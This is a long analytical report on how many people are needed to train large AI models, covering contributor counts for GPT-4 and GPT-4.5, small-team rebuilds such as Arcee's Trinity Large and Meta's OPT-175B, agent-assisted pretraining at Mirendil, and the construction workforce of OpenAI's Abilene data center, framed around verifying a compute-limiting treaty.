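Even a count of research staff alone would cover several projects. Anthropic sells Claude in four tiers, and some of its researchers will already be working on the next generation. Dividing the research staff by the number of models wouldn't give the number of people each model requires, because one improvement to the training software can serve all of them. If 60 people maintain software that three models use, a company that wanted only one model might still need most of the 60.

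The date of a payroll count also matters, because many people on Anthropic's payroll in September 2026 arrived too late to work on models it had released the previous winter. Investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median Anthropic employee has been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). This is consistent with the company having tripled in a year, which means at least two thirds of its staff joined during that year.

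For some developers, payroll isn't a reliable upper limit. Google DeepMind's payroll would leave out the people from other Google teams who worked on Gemini. No developer's payroll includes outside contractors or AI agents. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, the agents that Anthropic's employees directed interactively were working six hours for every hour the employees worked.

DeepSeek's credits are more useful here than a company total would be. DeepSeek is estimated to have had about 145 people in research and engineering at the end of 2025, about a twentieth of Anthropic's estimated technical staff nine months later. Much of the difference must come from the size of Anthropic's business and the number of things it builds, but nobody can work out how much without data on hours worked at the two companies.

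### Labor to recruit and people to keep silent

Part-time staff can expose a secret program as easily as full-time staff, so its managers would have to plan for headcount as well as FTEs. If GPT-4's 284 contributors each gave a fifth of their time, a secret program organized the same way would need about 57 FTEs of labor but would have to rely on 284 people to keep it secret.

The program could reduce its headcount by replacing part-timers with a smaller number of full-time employees. In principle, 57 full-time employees could supply the same labor as 284 part-timers, but a project may need someone who can find faulty chips for six weeks and someone who understands medical data for three, and one person is unlikely to be good at both. Managers might settle on 100 full-time specialists, which would cut headcount by 184 but mean paying for 43 more FTEs than the work requires.

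Part-time staff could also expose a secret project. If someone works on a secret model on Mondays and an ordinary product for the rest of the week, colleagues outside the program may ask about the missing day. Full-time staff can move to a separate site, although their old colleagues may wonder where they went.

People also leave during a long project, and each replacement adds someone who knows about the project without adding an FTE. If people left at DeepSeek's 2025 rate of about 5% a year and were replaced, a program with 57 full-time posts would have employed about 63 people after two years.

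The total number of employees would not help much in finding such a program inside a large company. Fifty-seven people were 15% of OpenAI's employees in February 2023, but they would be about 1% of Anthropic's in September 2026. Anthropic grew by an average of about 200 people a month between the end of 2024 and September 2026, so a team of 57 would equal little more than a week of growth.

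## Insider accounts and small-team builds

In April 2025, OpenAI released a video in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed GPT-4.5 with three of the people who built it. Altman said the model had taken "hundreds of people" and almost all of OpenAI's effort, according to *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, Deciphr AI's machine-made summary of the conversation. Alex Paino, one of the three, thought five to ten people could by then retrain GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two years earlier.

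GPT-4.5 was a first build, while retraining GPT-4 in 2025 would have been a rebuild, so these figures don't show one model's staff falling from hundreds to ten. A better baseline for GPT-4 is the 137 people OpenAI credited with making it. Paino's figure is 14 to 27 times smaller, but many of the 137 worked part-time, and he presumably meant full-time people. His figure is about six to eleven times smaller than the rough estimate of 57 FTEs for GPT-4.

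### What five to ten people would inherit

A team that already has the recipe can skip most of the early work. OpenAI's staff began work on GPT-4.5 about two years before its release and spent about a year preparing for the main training run. They did several very large trial runs, according to *GPT-4.5*, a page of transcribed video excerpts with technical comments. They also had to check whether improvements found in small models would still help in a large one, which a team retraining GPT-4 could simply look up.

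OpenAI's software had improved too. No single cluster had enough chips for GPT-4.5, so the company had to train it across several. Amin Tootoonchian, its chief system architect, said OpenAI couldn't have done this with exactly the same software it used for GPT-4. Software that can handle training GPT-4.5 probably makes training a GPT-4-sized model fairly routine. Hardware also gets easier to use with time, because new kinds of chips fail often at first and less often once engineers understand the causes.

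A bug in the GPT-4.5 run shows how much labor a later team can avoid. The training program crashed about once every hundred or thousand steps, which would have been easy to dismiss, and the engineers had several other problems that seemed unrelated. They voted on the likely cause, and the fewest votes went to the correct answer, a fault in a simple summing function in PyTorch, an open-source library that OpenAI had not written. Fixing it also solved the other problems. Anyone retraining GPT-4 afterward would benefit from that search without repeating it.

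Paino's figure of five to ten people leaves out those who made what the team would inherit, which includes much more than bug fixes. OpenAI credited 36 people with work on GPT-4's pretraining data, and a new team could reuse what they had collected. It would also have a working cluster, the outside staff who run it, and monitoring tools that help tell a broken chip from a mistake in the code. It could test the model on OpenAI's private software, which is useful because the model can't have seen it during training.

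The ten would also be OpenAI employees and probably some of its best. Ten equally talented engineers elsewhere would have to rediscover much that OpenAI has never published. "Retraining" may also cover only pretraining, in which case the estimate excludes most of the work of the 71 people whom OpenAI credited with reinforcement learning and alignment on GPT-4. The estimate of five to ten is best read as the number of people OpenAI would have had to assign to the job, given everything it already had.

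### Why the core team stays small

Hundreds of people worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, but they can't all have made the main decisions. Their work had to go into one model, so someone had to choose which improvements to include and make sure they worked together. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, warns that a company can do a lot of good small-scale research and still fail at this stage.

Lambert also blames politics. In a large organization, teams may push to get their own work into the model because they want a share of the credit. Senior managers may hold up a release until it includes results from their departments. Lambert thinks Google took longer than its main rivals to overcome such problems, and that Meta was still trying when he wrote. His opinion is informed but would be hard to test, because companies that struggle with large teams may also have other problems, such as poor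 data or bad technical decisions.

He says that adding people outside the core team to explore new training methods or prepare data can often speed up a project, although combining their results is difficult. A company might therefore need 100 people to supply a core team of ten with data, tools and tested ideas.

Lambert's own example of a shrinking team is Tülu 3, which had more than 20 authors but produced methods that two to four engineers could then apply. The original project lasted from mid-July to November 21, 2024. Twenty people working on it full-time would have put in about seven person-years, and the real figure was presumably lower.

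Even four engineers with the right instructions would need a cluster of chips. Tülu 3 used between 100 and 600 chips at a time throughout the project. Lambert advises companies that want a state-of-the-art model with more than 7 billion parameters to have at least 500 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

### Arcee's Trinity Large

Arcee AI, an American startup with about 30 employees, mostly customized other developers' models until 2025. In January 2026 it released Trinity Large, a model it pretrained itself, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 13 billion of them for each token, or fragment of text. Arcee's chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, told Lambert in Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models* that 13 people at the company worked on it every day. Arcee spent about $20 million over six months, including salaries and the cost of smaller models. Its total capital was just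 under $50 million, according to VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made, open source Trinity Large and 10T-checkpoint offer rare look*.

Thirteen people working for six months is 6.5 person-years. At the $330,000 per person per year that Cottier and colleagues assumed for older models, this would cost about $2 million, or roughly a tenth of Arcee's budget. Research staff made up at least 29% of the cost of the models in that study. One would expect a lower share for a rebuild like Arcee's, but some of the labor cost is probably included in what Arcee paid other companies.

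Arcee's team first spent about two months choosing a design from published research. They looked for methods that another developer had already used, or that came from a reputable team with convincing experiments. They then trained two smaller models on 512 chips each, one for a little over 30 days and the other for about 45, partly to find problems before the expensive run. They trained Trinity Large on 2,048 of Nvidia's new B300 chips for 33 days.

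A common rule of thumb puts the computation for such a run at six operations per active parameter per token. Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens, so the total was about

6 × (13 × 10^9) × (17 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 operations.

A company of 30 people has already done a training run that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban. The run slightly exceeded the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

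The figure of 13 people leaves out Arcee's partners. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) credits 66 people. Twenty-nine worked for Arcee, almost the whole company. Another seven worked for Prime Intellect, which managed the clusters, and 30 for DatologyAI, which prepared all the pretraining data. It also generated more than 8 trillion tokens of new text and code, largely by rewriting existing documents. Atkins described DatologyAI as almost an extension of Arcee's research team.

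Lambert thought 13 people was a reasonable number for a serious project, partly because a partner supplied the data. A team without such a partner could download an open dataset, but he expected the result to be somewhat worse. An inspector estimating how many people could reveal the project should start from 66, though some of them may have worked on it for only a few hours.

Arcee also relied heavily on work by people who appear on none of these lists. It adopted the training method Muon after the Chinese developer Moonshot had used it successfully to train Kimi. It built its training software on TorchTitan, an open-source program. Trinity Large is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. To spread tokens more evenly among the experts, the team started from a method that DeepSeek had published with V3.

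Even a rebuild that borrows from earlier work can need original research and some luck. In the first attempts at the full-size run, some of the model's experts, the subnetworks that each process part of the input, became overloaded, others stopped doing useful work, and the model stopped improving. The team tried several adjustments, but the problem kept coming back. With little time left, they made six changes at once, including a new balancing method they had devised and tested only briefly on very small models. The next run worked, but Sirovatka and colleagues don't know which of the changes fixed the problem because they had no time to test them separately.

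### How far Trinity Large was from the frontier

Atkins said Arcee's pretraining target was the base version of GLM-4.5, an open-weight Chinese model from July 2025 (open-weight means others can download the trained parameters). GLM-4.5 was not at the frontier, so Arcee wasn't trying to build the world's best model. Trinity Large's base model scored competitively with GLM-4.5's about six months later.

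The first public version was weaker after post-training because Arcee had used most of its cluster time for pretraining. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview* page compares the model with Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025. Trinity scored lower on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions (63.3% to 69.8%), and on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge (75.2% to 80.5%), but higher on a mathematics competition (24.0% to 19.3%).

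The distance to the best closed models was much greater. GPT-5.2 led the January 2026 version of an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis with 51 points, and the best open-weight model had 42, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The reasoning version of Trinity Large, which Arcee released in April, scored 31.9 on the index in May, according to Design for Online's *Arcee AI* (2026). Artificial Analysis may have changed its tests since January, so the 19-point gap with GPT-5.2 is approximate. Arcee built this version to compete with Claude Opus on agent tasks, The Decoder reported, and it may have been closer to the frontier on those tasks.

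Trinity Large compares much better with an older frontier model, GPT-4. On MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, the preview scored 87.2%, slightly above the 86.4% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 in March 2023. Less than three years after GPT-4's release, 13 people and their partners had matched it on a test that once helped define the frontier, which gives Paino's estimate some support from outside OpenAI. However, one knowledge test doesn't show that the two models are equal, and GPT-4 could also handle images.

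### OPT-175B, an earlier rebuild

Meta had tried something similar in 2021. Zhang, Roller and colleagues explained in *OPT* (2022) that they wanted to reproduce GPT-3 and share the result with other scientists. The paper has 19 authors. They copied most of GPT-3's design and settings, used datasets that others had collected, and relied partly on Nvidia's published training software. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) names six more people as advisers on responsible AI.

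The main run used 992 Nvidia A100 chips and lasted from November 5, 2021 to January 6, 2022. Hardware failures forced the engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times, about once every two days, and they estimated that the system restarted automatically more than 70 times. They also had to lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters, when training became unstable. Meta published the on-call engineers' 114-page logbook. The system was training for only about 52% to 59% of the period, according to *OPT-175B*, a page of technical notes on the project.

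OPT-175B, Meta's reproduction of GPT-3, roughly matched the original on 10 of 16 language tasks when given no examples, but tended to do worse than GPT-3 when given a few. Meta released it in May 2022, two years after GPT-3 came out. By then GPT-3 was well behind the frontier. Google's PaLM was generally better than either model, and OpenAI was about three months from finishing GPT-4's training.

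| | Trinity Large | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Release | January 2026 | May 2022 |
| People | 13 at Arcee daily; 66 credited at three companies | 19 authors |
| Length of main run | 33 days | 63 days, including stoppages |
| Chips | 2,048 B300s | 992 A100s |
| Training computation | About 1.3 × 10^24 operations | About 4.3 × 10^23 operations |
| Cost | About $20 million, with smaller models and salaries | About $3 million for the main run, at an assumed $2 per chip-hour |
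| Model it aimed to match | GLM-4.5 base, six months old | GPT-3, two years old |

The 19 authors can be compared with the 31 people credited for GPT-3, since both numbers count names on a paper. The drop is about 40%, far smaller than the reductions of fivefold to tenfold or more that Lambert and Paino describe. Some of the 19 may have done little, and GPT-3's list was already short. Still, the largest reductions come from experts' estimates of how small a team could be, and the teams that actually did the work were larger. Meta and Arcee may not have tried to minimize headcount.

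Experience also affected how much help a team needed. *Publication decisions for large language models* estimates that if OpenAI had published GPT-3's training code in advance, it would have saved Meta about two weeks on OPT-175B. It would have saved about two months for EleutherAI, a research collective that was building a smaller model with less experience and fewer people. Meta's engineers could fill in most of what the GPT-3 paper left out. A hidden program staffed by newcomers would probably gain more from published code, or from hiring someone who had done the work before.

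### Could a small team do a first build?

Trinity Large and OPT-175B show that a few dozen people can rebuild a model whose general design is public. They don't show that such a team could build the best model available, because neither model was close to that when it came out. Both are also successes, and failed attempts may go unreported. Arcee had never pretrained anything like Trinity Large, and if its last attempt had failed, it might not have published a report listing the people involved. Nobody knows how many small teams have tried this and quietly given up.

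GPT-3 is better evidence for small first builds. OpenAI credited only 31 people, and the model was ahead of its rivals in 2020. But the company's later first builds, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, took many more people. Some of that growth may have helped OpenAI finish sooner. A company in a race will hire 100 extra people to finish three months earlier, while a state with no close rival might accept the delay. A smaller first build is therefore plausible, but no recent team has shown that it works.

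Open publication may make the distinction between first builds and rebuilds less important. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers built their own within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) speculatively estimates that o1 took ten times as much computation to train as DeepSeek-R1. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. If every first build is reproduced this quickly, a small team can stay close to the frontier by copying, and would have to invent only the last step itself.

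A small team can also build on existing models. It can skip pretraining by starting from open weights, as the Tülu 3 team did with Llama. It can also train on answers written by a stronger model, usually called distillation, as Arcee did for part of its post-training. Epoch AI thinks distillation could let a developer get close to frontier performance with several times less computation. Distilled models may do worse outside the tasks their developers chose, and developers would still need their own systems for reinforcement learning.

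Epoch AI doubts that this is enough to overcome a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. The leading companies can read the same papers and copy from smaller rivals. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and by then the leaders would have advanced further. MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers with far less computing power than the leaders, still use much more of it on experiments than on final training runs. People have to design those experiments and interpret the results, so copying hasn't removed the need for researchers.

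For a treaty, though, what a model can do may matter more than how far it is from the frontier. Epoch AI finds that open models have trailed the best closed ones by a roughly constant amount of time. If so, the models that a small team can rebuild are improving about as fast as the frontier, and reaching any fixed level of capability takes fewer and fewer people. Thirteen people might be able to break a limit that only a large company could have broken a few years earlier.

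That depends on companies continuing to publish. Alibaba had shown signs of moving toward closed models by April 2026, and Meta was planning to keep its next generation closed at first. If an agreement stopped open publication as well as training, a small hidden program would have no new methods to copy.

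## How far AI agents reduce the staff needed

In April 2025, Paino estimated that five to ten people could retrain GPT-4. In October 2026, Mirendil's post *Pretraining at scale without a pretraining team* described a project in which one researcher produced Mirendil-Base, a coding model with between 100 billion and 500 billion parameters. The project took three and a half months and used less than $10 million of computing. It is a rare case of a developer deliberately keeping headcount as low as it could. Mirendil wanted to find out whether one person could manage the whole job with agents, according to *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* (杨, 2026).

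### How one researcher built Mirendil-Base

Mirendil required the researcher to start without any existing code and did not allow a ready-made pretraining framework, 字母榜 reported. It allowed the general-purpose libraries PyTorch and JAX, and popular open-source projects could serve as examples. The agents built everything else, including the training software, the data pipeline and the model's architecture. Arcee had started with more help, since it adapted an existing training program and had another company prepare its data.

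All the training data was public, including code from GitHub, web pages and published datasets. Mirendil bought no data. It also used no synthetic data or distillation, so copying from a stronger model can't explain its result.

The agents wrote more than 99% of the code, ran the experiments and looked for the causes of failures. The researcher decided what to try and which results to trust, and stepped in when necessary. The 99% figure doesn't measure how much labor the agents saved, because a researcher who writes no code can still spend all day reading results.

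One person working for three and a half months is about 0.3 person-years. Arcee's 13 people put in 6.5 person-years on Trinity Large, more than 20 times as much, but they also did some post-training and trained two smaller models. If all of Mirendil's roughly 20 employees had worked full-time on Mirendil-Base, they would have put in 5.8 person-years, close to Arcee's figure. There is no sign that they did, but that is the most labor the company's own staff could have supplied.

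The researcher's pay was probably a small part of the cost. At the $1.2 million a year that Anthropic spends per employee, three and a half months of work would cost $350,000. If the computing cost was close to $10 million, that is about 3% of the total, far below the shares that Cottier and colleagues estimated for staff on older models.

### Test results against Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4

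Mirendil tested how well its model could predict code in seven repositories that outside programmers had published after its training. The score is in bits per byte:

bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ p(tᵢ)

Here B is the length of the code in bytes, and p(tᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it. Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026) gives these results:

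| Model | Bits per byte | Type of model |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.193 | Post-trained |
| Mirendil-Base | 0.222 | Base |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.242 | Post-trained |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.243 | Base |
| Nemotron-550B-Base | 0.247 | Base |

Mirendil-Base scored 15% worse than Kimi K3, and DeepSeek's model scored 9% worse than Mirendil-Base. Base models usually do better on this kind of test than post-trained ones, as 字母榜 pointed out, so Kimi K3's real lead is probably larger than 15%, and Mirendil's win over GLM-5.3 means less than it seems to. The comparisons with DeepSeek and Nemotron are fairer because all three are base models, though Mirendil built its model for code and DeepSeek's is general-purpose.

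Predicting code is also easier than writing software that works. None of the models in the test came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the scores don't show how far Mirendil-Base was from the frontier.

Magic, another startup, has beaten open base models on prediction tests for even less money. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* describes matching DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base for roughly $0.5 million, with about a fiftieth of the computation. A run costing about $4 million then beat every publicly available base model. Mirendil, too, credits some of its efficiency to a better architecture, a better data mixture and faster low-level code. Some of Mirendil's success may therefore reflect how cheap pretraining has become for anyone with good methods, with or without agents.

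The figure of one researcher covers only the pretraining of Mirendil-Base. Mirendil announced it as a pretrained model and by mid-November had post-trained it into Fern, a model for coding and research, MoveTheNeedle.news reported. OpenAI credited 71 people with reinforcement learning and alignment on GPT-4, so the figure leaves out work that usually takes a large part of the staff.

A separate test, PostTrainBench, examined whether agents can do that part. Agents received one of four small pretrained models, a target benchmark and ten hours on one H100 chip, and had to build the whole training process themselves. In early results, they could do the work but not as well as people, as Clark reported in *ImportAI 449*. The largest model had only 4 billion parameters, and the agents were older than those available in late 2026, so the test is a poor guide to what agents can now do with full-size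 models.

### People missing from Mirendil's count

Mirendil has a multi-year agreement to use Google's cloud chips and Nvidia's infrastructure, and Baseten supports some of its reinforcement learning. A count of everyone the model required should include the engineers who keep those machines working, even though Mirendil didn't run its own data centers.

The project also relied on people who had written open-source software and published data. A new team could reuse even more of this work. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the open-source project Marin combined 152 open datasets containing 25 trillion tokens, one and a half times as many as Arcee used for Trinity Large. The Marin team removed duplicates and benchmark answers, then ran just over 1,000 small training experiments to decide how much of each kind of text to use. It has published its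 code and experimental results. OpenAI needed 36 people for GPT-4's pretraining data, but a team that started from Marin's work might need only one or two.

The largest omission is the labor behind the agents. Mirendil-Base was the first model in the company's series, so the agents that built it presumably ran on models from other developers. Thousands of people may have helped make those models. Mirendil didn't have to hire any of them, just as Arcee didn't have to hire the inventors of Muon, but it needed access to the models. A state without access to the best commercial models would have to use weaker agents or run an open-weight model on its own chips.

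Experience also matters. Mirendil's staff came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and one of its founders built the first version of Anthropic's platform for automating AI research. The researcher could ask these colleagues for advice, even if none of them worked on the project. 字母榜 doubts that an ordinary engineer could have directed the agents as well as the researcher did.

### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

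Large developers have measured how much agents help people on bigger and more varied projects. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) compares the agents' activity with human labor and covers how researchers spend their time, as well as results such as the number of experiments and the amount of code changed.

OpenAI's agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers chose which tasks to delegate and probably kept back many that they expected agents to fail, so the success rate across all research tasks of that length would be lower.

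An agent that succeeds 46% of the time also saves less than 46% of the labor. Suppose a researcher delegates a three-hour task, spends 20 minutes explaining it and checking the result, and does the whole task without the agent if it fails. On average, the researcher will spend just under two hours on the task, a saving of about 35%. The saving would be larger if failed attempts left some useful code, and smaller if a mistake went unnoticed.

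Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models. A small team could therefore have agents do much of its training-run monitoring but would still need an experienced inference engineer.

OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily despite the failures. In June 2026, agents in the research organization still worked fewer total hours than its people did. They later worked 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labor, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. A growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once.

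The figure measures how long the agents run, which is a poor guide to how much useful research they produce, as The Rundown AI pointed out. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the total. The human side of the ratio also includes people in support roles. The figure is therefore not equivalent to three extra researchers for each human one.

At the prices OpenAI charges customers, agent use by researchers at the 90th percentile cost more than $7,000 a day, and Udinmwen put the top figure at $23,000. An employee paid for at $1.2 million a year costs about $4,800 per working day, so the heaviest users may already cost less than their agents, although OpenAI presumably pays less than its customers do. Even at $23,000 a day, three and a half months of agent use would cost about $2.4 million, well within Mirendil's budget.

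OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an AI research "intern", which can handle well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take several days. The company aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic reach different answers

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company saw no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

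The 88% figure is the share of changes that involved a person, and it does not measure how much time people spent on each one. A two-minute correction counts the same as two days of programming. DeepMind could therefore have cut its programming labor substantially even with people involved in 88% of changes. Agents made the other 12% alone, but those may well have been the simplest changes.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, found a much larger effect at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It wrote that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR had access to the company's internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR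 found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Anthropic may have better agents or use them more effectively. The two findings also come from different measures. A company can have agents write most of its code and still progress no faster than before if it is short of chips or good ideas. Google DeepMind's position has become less clear since October. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its senior leaders, called AI's help in building successor models a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

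### Fewer people or more output

Agents can let a developer build the same model with fewer people, which Mirendil tested, or let the same people do more, which METR mostly measured. If 100 researchers each become twice as productive, their company could build the same model on the same schedule with 50 of them, or keep all 100 and test twice as many ideas.

The work that agents can't do limits how far a team can shrink. Suppose agents can help with a share *a* of a project's labor and cut the human time on that share by a factor of *s*. The fraction of human labor left is

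1 − a + a/s

If agents make 70% of the work ten times faster, 37% of the labor remains, so a project that once took 100 person-months takes 37. Even if agents eliminated the labor in that 70%, the project would still take 30 person-months. According to Help Net Security's account of OpenAI's research, tasks that are hard to automate take up more of researchers' time as the rest gets faster, and could come to limit progress.

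By this formula, agents would have to remove 98% of the labor to reduce a team of 50 to one researcher. That is hard to reconcile with a 46% success rate on tasks of a few hours, even allowing for the difference between the two companies. Mirendil's researcher probably also had less to do. Mirendil-Base handles only code, and other people had already worked out how to train models of its size. A lone researcher also doesn't have to hold meetings or debate whose ideas to use.

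The second effect is harder to convert into headcount. Researchers compete for the same chips, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles progress. If progress grew with the square root of research labor, for example, doubling it would take four times the labor. Agents that doubled progress would then have the same effect as quadrupling the research staff, and a company using them could keep its old pace with a quarter of its researchers, rather than half. Nobody has measured the relationship between research labor and progress well enough to do this calculation for Anthropic.

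Large developers may keep hiring even as the minimum team shrinks. If agents make each researcher more productive, adding another researcher becomes more valuable, at least while there are enough chips for the extra experiments. Anthropic spent nearly three times as much on computing and infrastructure as on personnel in the first half of 2026, so someone who helps it use its chips slightly better can easily be worth $1.2 million a year. Competing companies also hire to finish sooner, and many of the new employees sell or support products.

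That is how Anthropic could triple its staff in the same year that agents took over much of its programming. Its growth is weak evidence that a small team can't build a frontier model, and Mirendil's project is weak evidence that Anthropic could do without most of its researchers.

### Rivals keep raising the standard

GLM-5.3 was one of the models Mirendil-Base beat in October. By late November its Chinese developer, Z.ai, had released a successor, GLM-5.4, as Willison (2026) noted. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* dates the new model to November 23 and lists its size as about 750 billion parameters. It was Z.ai's first model to run some layers more than once per token, which makes the network deeper without adding parameters. Thinking Machines Lab had released a model with a similar design three days earlier.

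A small team that wants to stay competitive has to learn such methods, test them and fit them into its own software. Agents speed up this work, but they also speed it up for larger rivals, which can run many more experiments and use their newest models internally before anyone else can rent them.

The faster frontier models improve, the further behind a delay leaves a team. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, they improve as much in the three and a half months that Mirendil spent on pretraining as they used to in seven. A team might therefore need half as many people to build a given model and still finish further behind the frontier.

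A treaty limit, by contrast, stays the same when Z.ai releases a new model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would allow up to 10^24 operations. Magic's $0.5 million run used well under that, about half as much computation as GPT-3.

### The smallest credible team in late 2026

Agents have replaced the most labor in writing routine code, running experiments and monitoring training runs. OpenAI credited 24 people with monitoring GPT-4's training run. A few people with agents could probably do this now, but someone would still have to be available at night because an undetected fault can waste days of computing.

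The people who decide what to try and which results to believe are much harder to replace. Mirendil left both decisions to its researcher. Agents may need frequent human help even when software can check their work. In September 2026 the research organization Resolution had agents translate a famous mathematical proof into a language that software can verify, and a researcher intervened about 30 times in a week, EconoTimes reported. Training experiments have no such automatic check. A model's score may rise because of a good idea, a lucky run or test questions that leaked into the training data, and someone has to work out which.

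Agents also often get close to a working program without finishing it. In October, ProgramBench, which tests agents on recreating existing software, listed Claude Opus 5.5 as fully solving 18.5% of tasks and almost solving another 70.5%. A nearly correct program may be good enough for a quick experiment, but it is much less useful for a training run on thousands of chips, where the last few errors can stop the model from learning.

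Inference engineers may be the hardest programmers to replace with agents. A developer that never sells its model doesn't need software for serving millions of customers, but it still needs inference for reinforcement learning, which requires the model to produce huge numbers of attempts. Slow inference software would leave expensive chips idle. Agents fail three quarters of the complex tasks in this area at OpenAI, so a team without these engineers would be taking a large risk.

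The table roughly estimates the staff needed to rebuild a general-purpose text model that is some months behind the frontier. It assumes experienced people, good agents, public data and a cluster that someone else runs. The numbers are judgments based on the evidence above, since no developer has tested a team of exactly this kind.

| Work | People |
|---|---|
| Choosing the architecture and data, and directing pretraining | 2–3 |
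| Training and inference software | 2–4 |
| Post-training | 2–4 |
| Evaluation | 1–2 |
| **Total** | **7–13** |

This range is close to the 13 people who worked on Trinity Large every day, and it overlaps with Paino's five to ten for GPT-4. Agents haven't pushed it lower because the model would have to be much better than GPT-4 and would need the extensive reinforcement learning that GPT-4 never had. One person might be able to do the pretraining alone, as at Mirendil, but the whole project would then depend on that person's health and judgment.

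A first build probably still needs at least dozens of people, because agents have replaced people least in the search for new ideas. The companies with the best agents still employ large research staffs, though competition among them may be a large part of the reason.

Mirendil's next models could lower this estimate. In October, Mirendil-Base-Large, with 500 billion to 2 trillion parameters, was 80% through its training. Mirendil-Base-XL, with 2 trillion to 10 trillion, was only 19% through but scored nearly as high as Large. If XL reaches the frontier, as Mirendil intends, and the company can show that only a few people worked on it, an estimate of at least dozens of people for a first build will look too high.

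## Data center staff, suppliers and data workers

The estimate of seven to 13 people for a rebuild assumes that someone else runs the cluster. Building and running a large cluster takes far more people than training a model on it. Oracle executive Matt Souders wrote in *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene* (2026) that as many as 9,000 workers have been on site at OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas. Almost none of these workers would appear on a model's contributor list.

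### Building the Abilene campus

The developer Crusoe built the Abilene campus, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives a November 2026 estimate of 824 megawatts (MW) of power for computing equipment across the eight buildings. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, Crusoe has said that each building holds 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which makes about 400,000 in all.

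The construction crew at the Abilene, Texas, data center grew larger than planned. In May 2025, the plan was for nearly 5,000 workers at the peak, Converge Digest reported in *1.2GW AI Campus in Abilene Moves to Phase Two* (2025). By September, more than 6,400 were on site every day, according to an Oracle fact sheet (2025). Late that year, Crusoe put the daily number at 7,000, as reported in w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*. One contractor had about 1,800 craft workers there at its peak and drew its West Texas crews from 37 states, Construction Digest reported.

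Souders also wrote that the site had taken nearly 20 million hours of work by June 2026. At 2,000 hours a year, that is about 10,000 person-years, or an average of 5,000 full-time workers for two years. If the labor was divided equally among the eight buildings, each took about 1,250 person-years, roughly ten times the 120 person-years that the rough estimate gave as a minimum for GPT-4's research staff.

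Probably more than 9,000 people have worked at Abilene. Oracle's figure of 9,000 could count the workers on the busiest day or everyone who ever worked there. The busiest day is more likely, because 7,000 people were already coming to the site daily in late 2025. Research on boomtowns in the American West found that construction crews turned over at 100% to 200% a year, according to Quartz (2026). At those rates, a site with an average crew of 5,000 would employ 15,000 to 25,000 different people over two years. Abilene's turnover may have been lower.

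### Work done once and work that continues

Electricians do much of the construction work. Electrical subcontractors receive 45% to 70% of a data center's construction budget, according to electricians' union figures in Insurance Journal (2026). A master electrician in Abilene told CNBC that one local company lost 42 workers in one day as electricians left for data center sites, according to Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026). He said the sites paid at least three times what he could.

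Most of these people leave when the buildings are finished, but nearly every kind of work continues with a smaller permanent staff. The table draws on the roles that Quartz describes and those that another Oracle executive, Pitcock (2026), describes in the post *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*.

| Work | Needed once | Continues |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Clearing land, putting up buildings | Building repairs |
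| Electrical and cooling | Wiring, substations, chillers | Engineers who maintain and repair the equipment |
| Power supply | Building a gas plant on site | Turbine operators |
| Servers | Installing and testing racks of chips | Technicians who replace failed parts |
| Networking | Laying cable between racks | Technicians who trace faults and check repairs |
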